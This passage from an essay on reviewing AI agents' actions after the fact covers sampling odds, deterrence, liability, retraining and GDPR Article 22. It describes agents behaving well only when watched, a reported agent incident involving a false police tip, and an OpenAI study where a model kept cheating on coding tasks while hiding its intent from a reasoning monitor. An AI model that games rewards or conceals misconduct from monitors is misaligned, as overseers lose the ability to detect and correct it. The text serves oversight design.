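Better selection helps far more than a slightly larger sample. Suppose a monitor picks the most suspicious 1% of actions for review, and these include 20% of the bad ones. The reviewer's workload stays the same, but rd rises to 0.1.

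| Bad actions | Random 1% reviewed | Most suspicious 1% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 87.8% |
| 100 | 39.4% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that each bad action has the same chance of being caught, regardless of what happened to the others. Real reviews often break this assumption. If the company samples whole sessions and all 20 bad actions occur in one session, the reviewer either reads that session or doesn't, so the chance of catching any of them falls from 9.5% to about 1%.

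It also assumes that r and d don't affect each other. As with approval prompts, doubling the reviews without adding reviewers may halve the attention each one gets, leaving rd unchanged. The agent must also be unable to tell which actions a person will read. If it can tell, it may behave well only in those, which would push the effective r for its bad actions toward zero.

Software can read everything, which no human reviewer can, but a wide search can still have gaps. After the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and noticed them only in August, while preparing files for an outside review by METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which a better reviewer could not have caught because r for that set had been zero. Anthropic then searched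 about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other incidents as serious.

### Deterring a system that bears no penalty

A penalty deters when its expected cost exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If G is the gain, S the penalty and p the chance of getting caught, the rule-breaker comes out behind when:

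pS > G

With the 1% review above, p is 0.5% for a single action, so the penalty has to be more than 200 times the gain. If a company saves $50 each time it lets an agent skip a check, the penalty must be over $10,000. A company can make this calculation, so a penalty can deter an agent's operator, but changing the agent itself takes other means.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about discounts for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The damages were about 650 Canadian dollars, which is trivial for an airline, and most customers wouldn't sue over that amount, so p is very small.

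Liability can also discourage operators from looking for incidents. The Philadelphia police learned about the false tip only because Anthropic searched its records and told them. A company that pays only for the incidents it discloses saves money by not searching. A sensible rule would punish late reporting or concealment much more heavily than prompt reporting. That would have given Anthropic credit for disclosing the tip and a reason to find it sooner.

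Taking away the agent's permission, as Anthropic's internet cutoff does, prevents the next bad act whether or not the agent cares, much as confiscating a driver's license does more than a fine to keep the driver off the road. It also deters the people who depend on the agent, because their work slows down. That slowdown may lead a manager under pressure to restore the permission early, so someone else should decide when to restore it.

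Retraining can change how the agent behaves, which makes it the nearest thing to a deterrent that acts on the agent itself, but it can also teach the agent to hide misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when its written reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. The penalty had reduced d without making the model honest. A company should therefore keep some of its monitors out of training, to tell whether the agent has improved or only become harder to catch.

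### The right to have a person look again

European law gives some people affected by an automated decision a right to have it reviewed. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, people generally have the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan, if it is based solely on automated processing. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

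European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the human must have the authority and competence to change the result. Uber removed several drivers from its platform for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in most of them was little more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on Article 22. The ruling is a useful precedent for cases where an employee only confirms an AI agent's decisions.

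As a constraint on agents, the right depends on the affected person to object, and people can't contest a decision they don't know about. The decision also normally stays in effect until the company responds. The company has a month to do so, which it can extend by two more, and a driver without work may not be able to wait that long. Most of what the server agent does falls outside the article because isolating a machine is not usually a decision about a person, though locking an employee's account on suspicion of theft might be.

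### When review has worked

Review after the act has constrained it most where the reviewer was independent, a deadline applied, the act or its benefits would lapse unless approved, and the reviewer could order a real remedy. None of the cases here fully met all four conditions.

| Review | Independent reviewer | Deadline | If the reviewer does nothing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1861 | Yes, but facing a war | None | The measures continue | Repeal |
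| FISA emergency wiretap | Yes, but usually hears one side | Seven days | The wiretap ends | Bar on using the information |
| Tariff ruling | Yes | None | The tariffs continue | Refunds and an end to the power |
| Anthropic's review of its agents | No, though METR gets some files | None published | The agent continues | Blocking, retraining, loss of access |
| GDPR Article 22 | No, the company reviews itself | One month, extendable | The decision usually stands | A changed decision |

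The default, meaning what happens if no one reviews the act, matters most when the reviewer is busy or reluctant. Congress skipped its six-monthly reviews of national emergencies for decades and the emergencies continued, whereas a FISA wiretap can't continue without review. The tariff case had the best remedy, but it came only after the government had collected the tariffs for a year.

Copying the FISA default exactly would be a mistake for the server agent, because the attacker could get back in if the isolation lapsed. If staff miss the review deadline, the company could instead leave the machine isolated and suspend the agent's permission, so that the agent has to page an engineer before it isolates another. This gives staff a strong reason to do the review. An attacker could stage break-ins to overwhelm the reviewers, just as they could to use up a daily cap, so the company would need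 extra reviewers on call.

The reviewer should work outside the security team and read the original network records. They need the authority to reconnect a machine, charge the downtime to the team that enabled the agent, and narrow the rule. If a disk were wiped or a customer list leaked, the reviewer could not undo the harm and would have only the last two powers.
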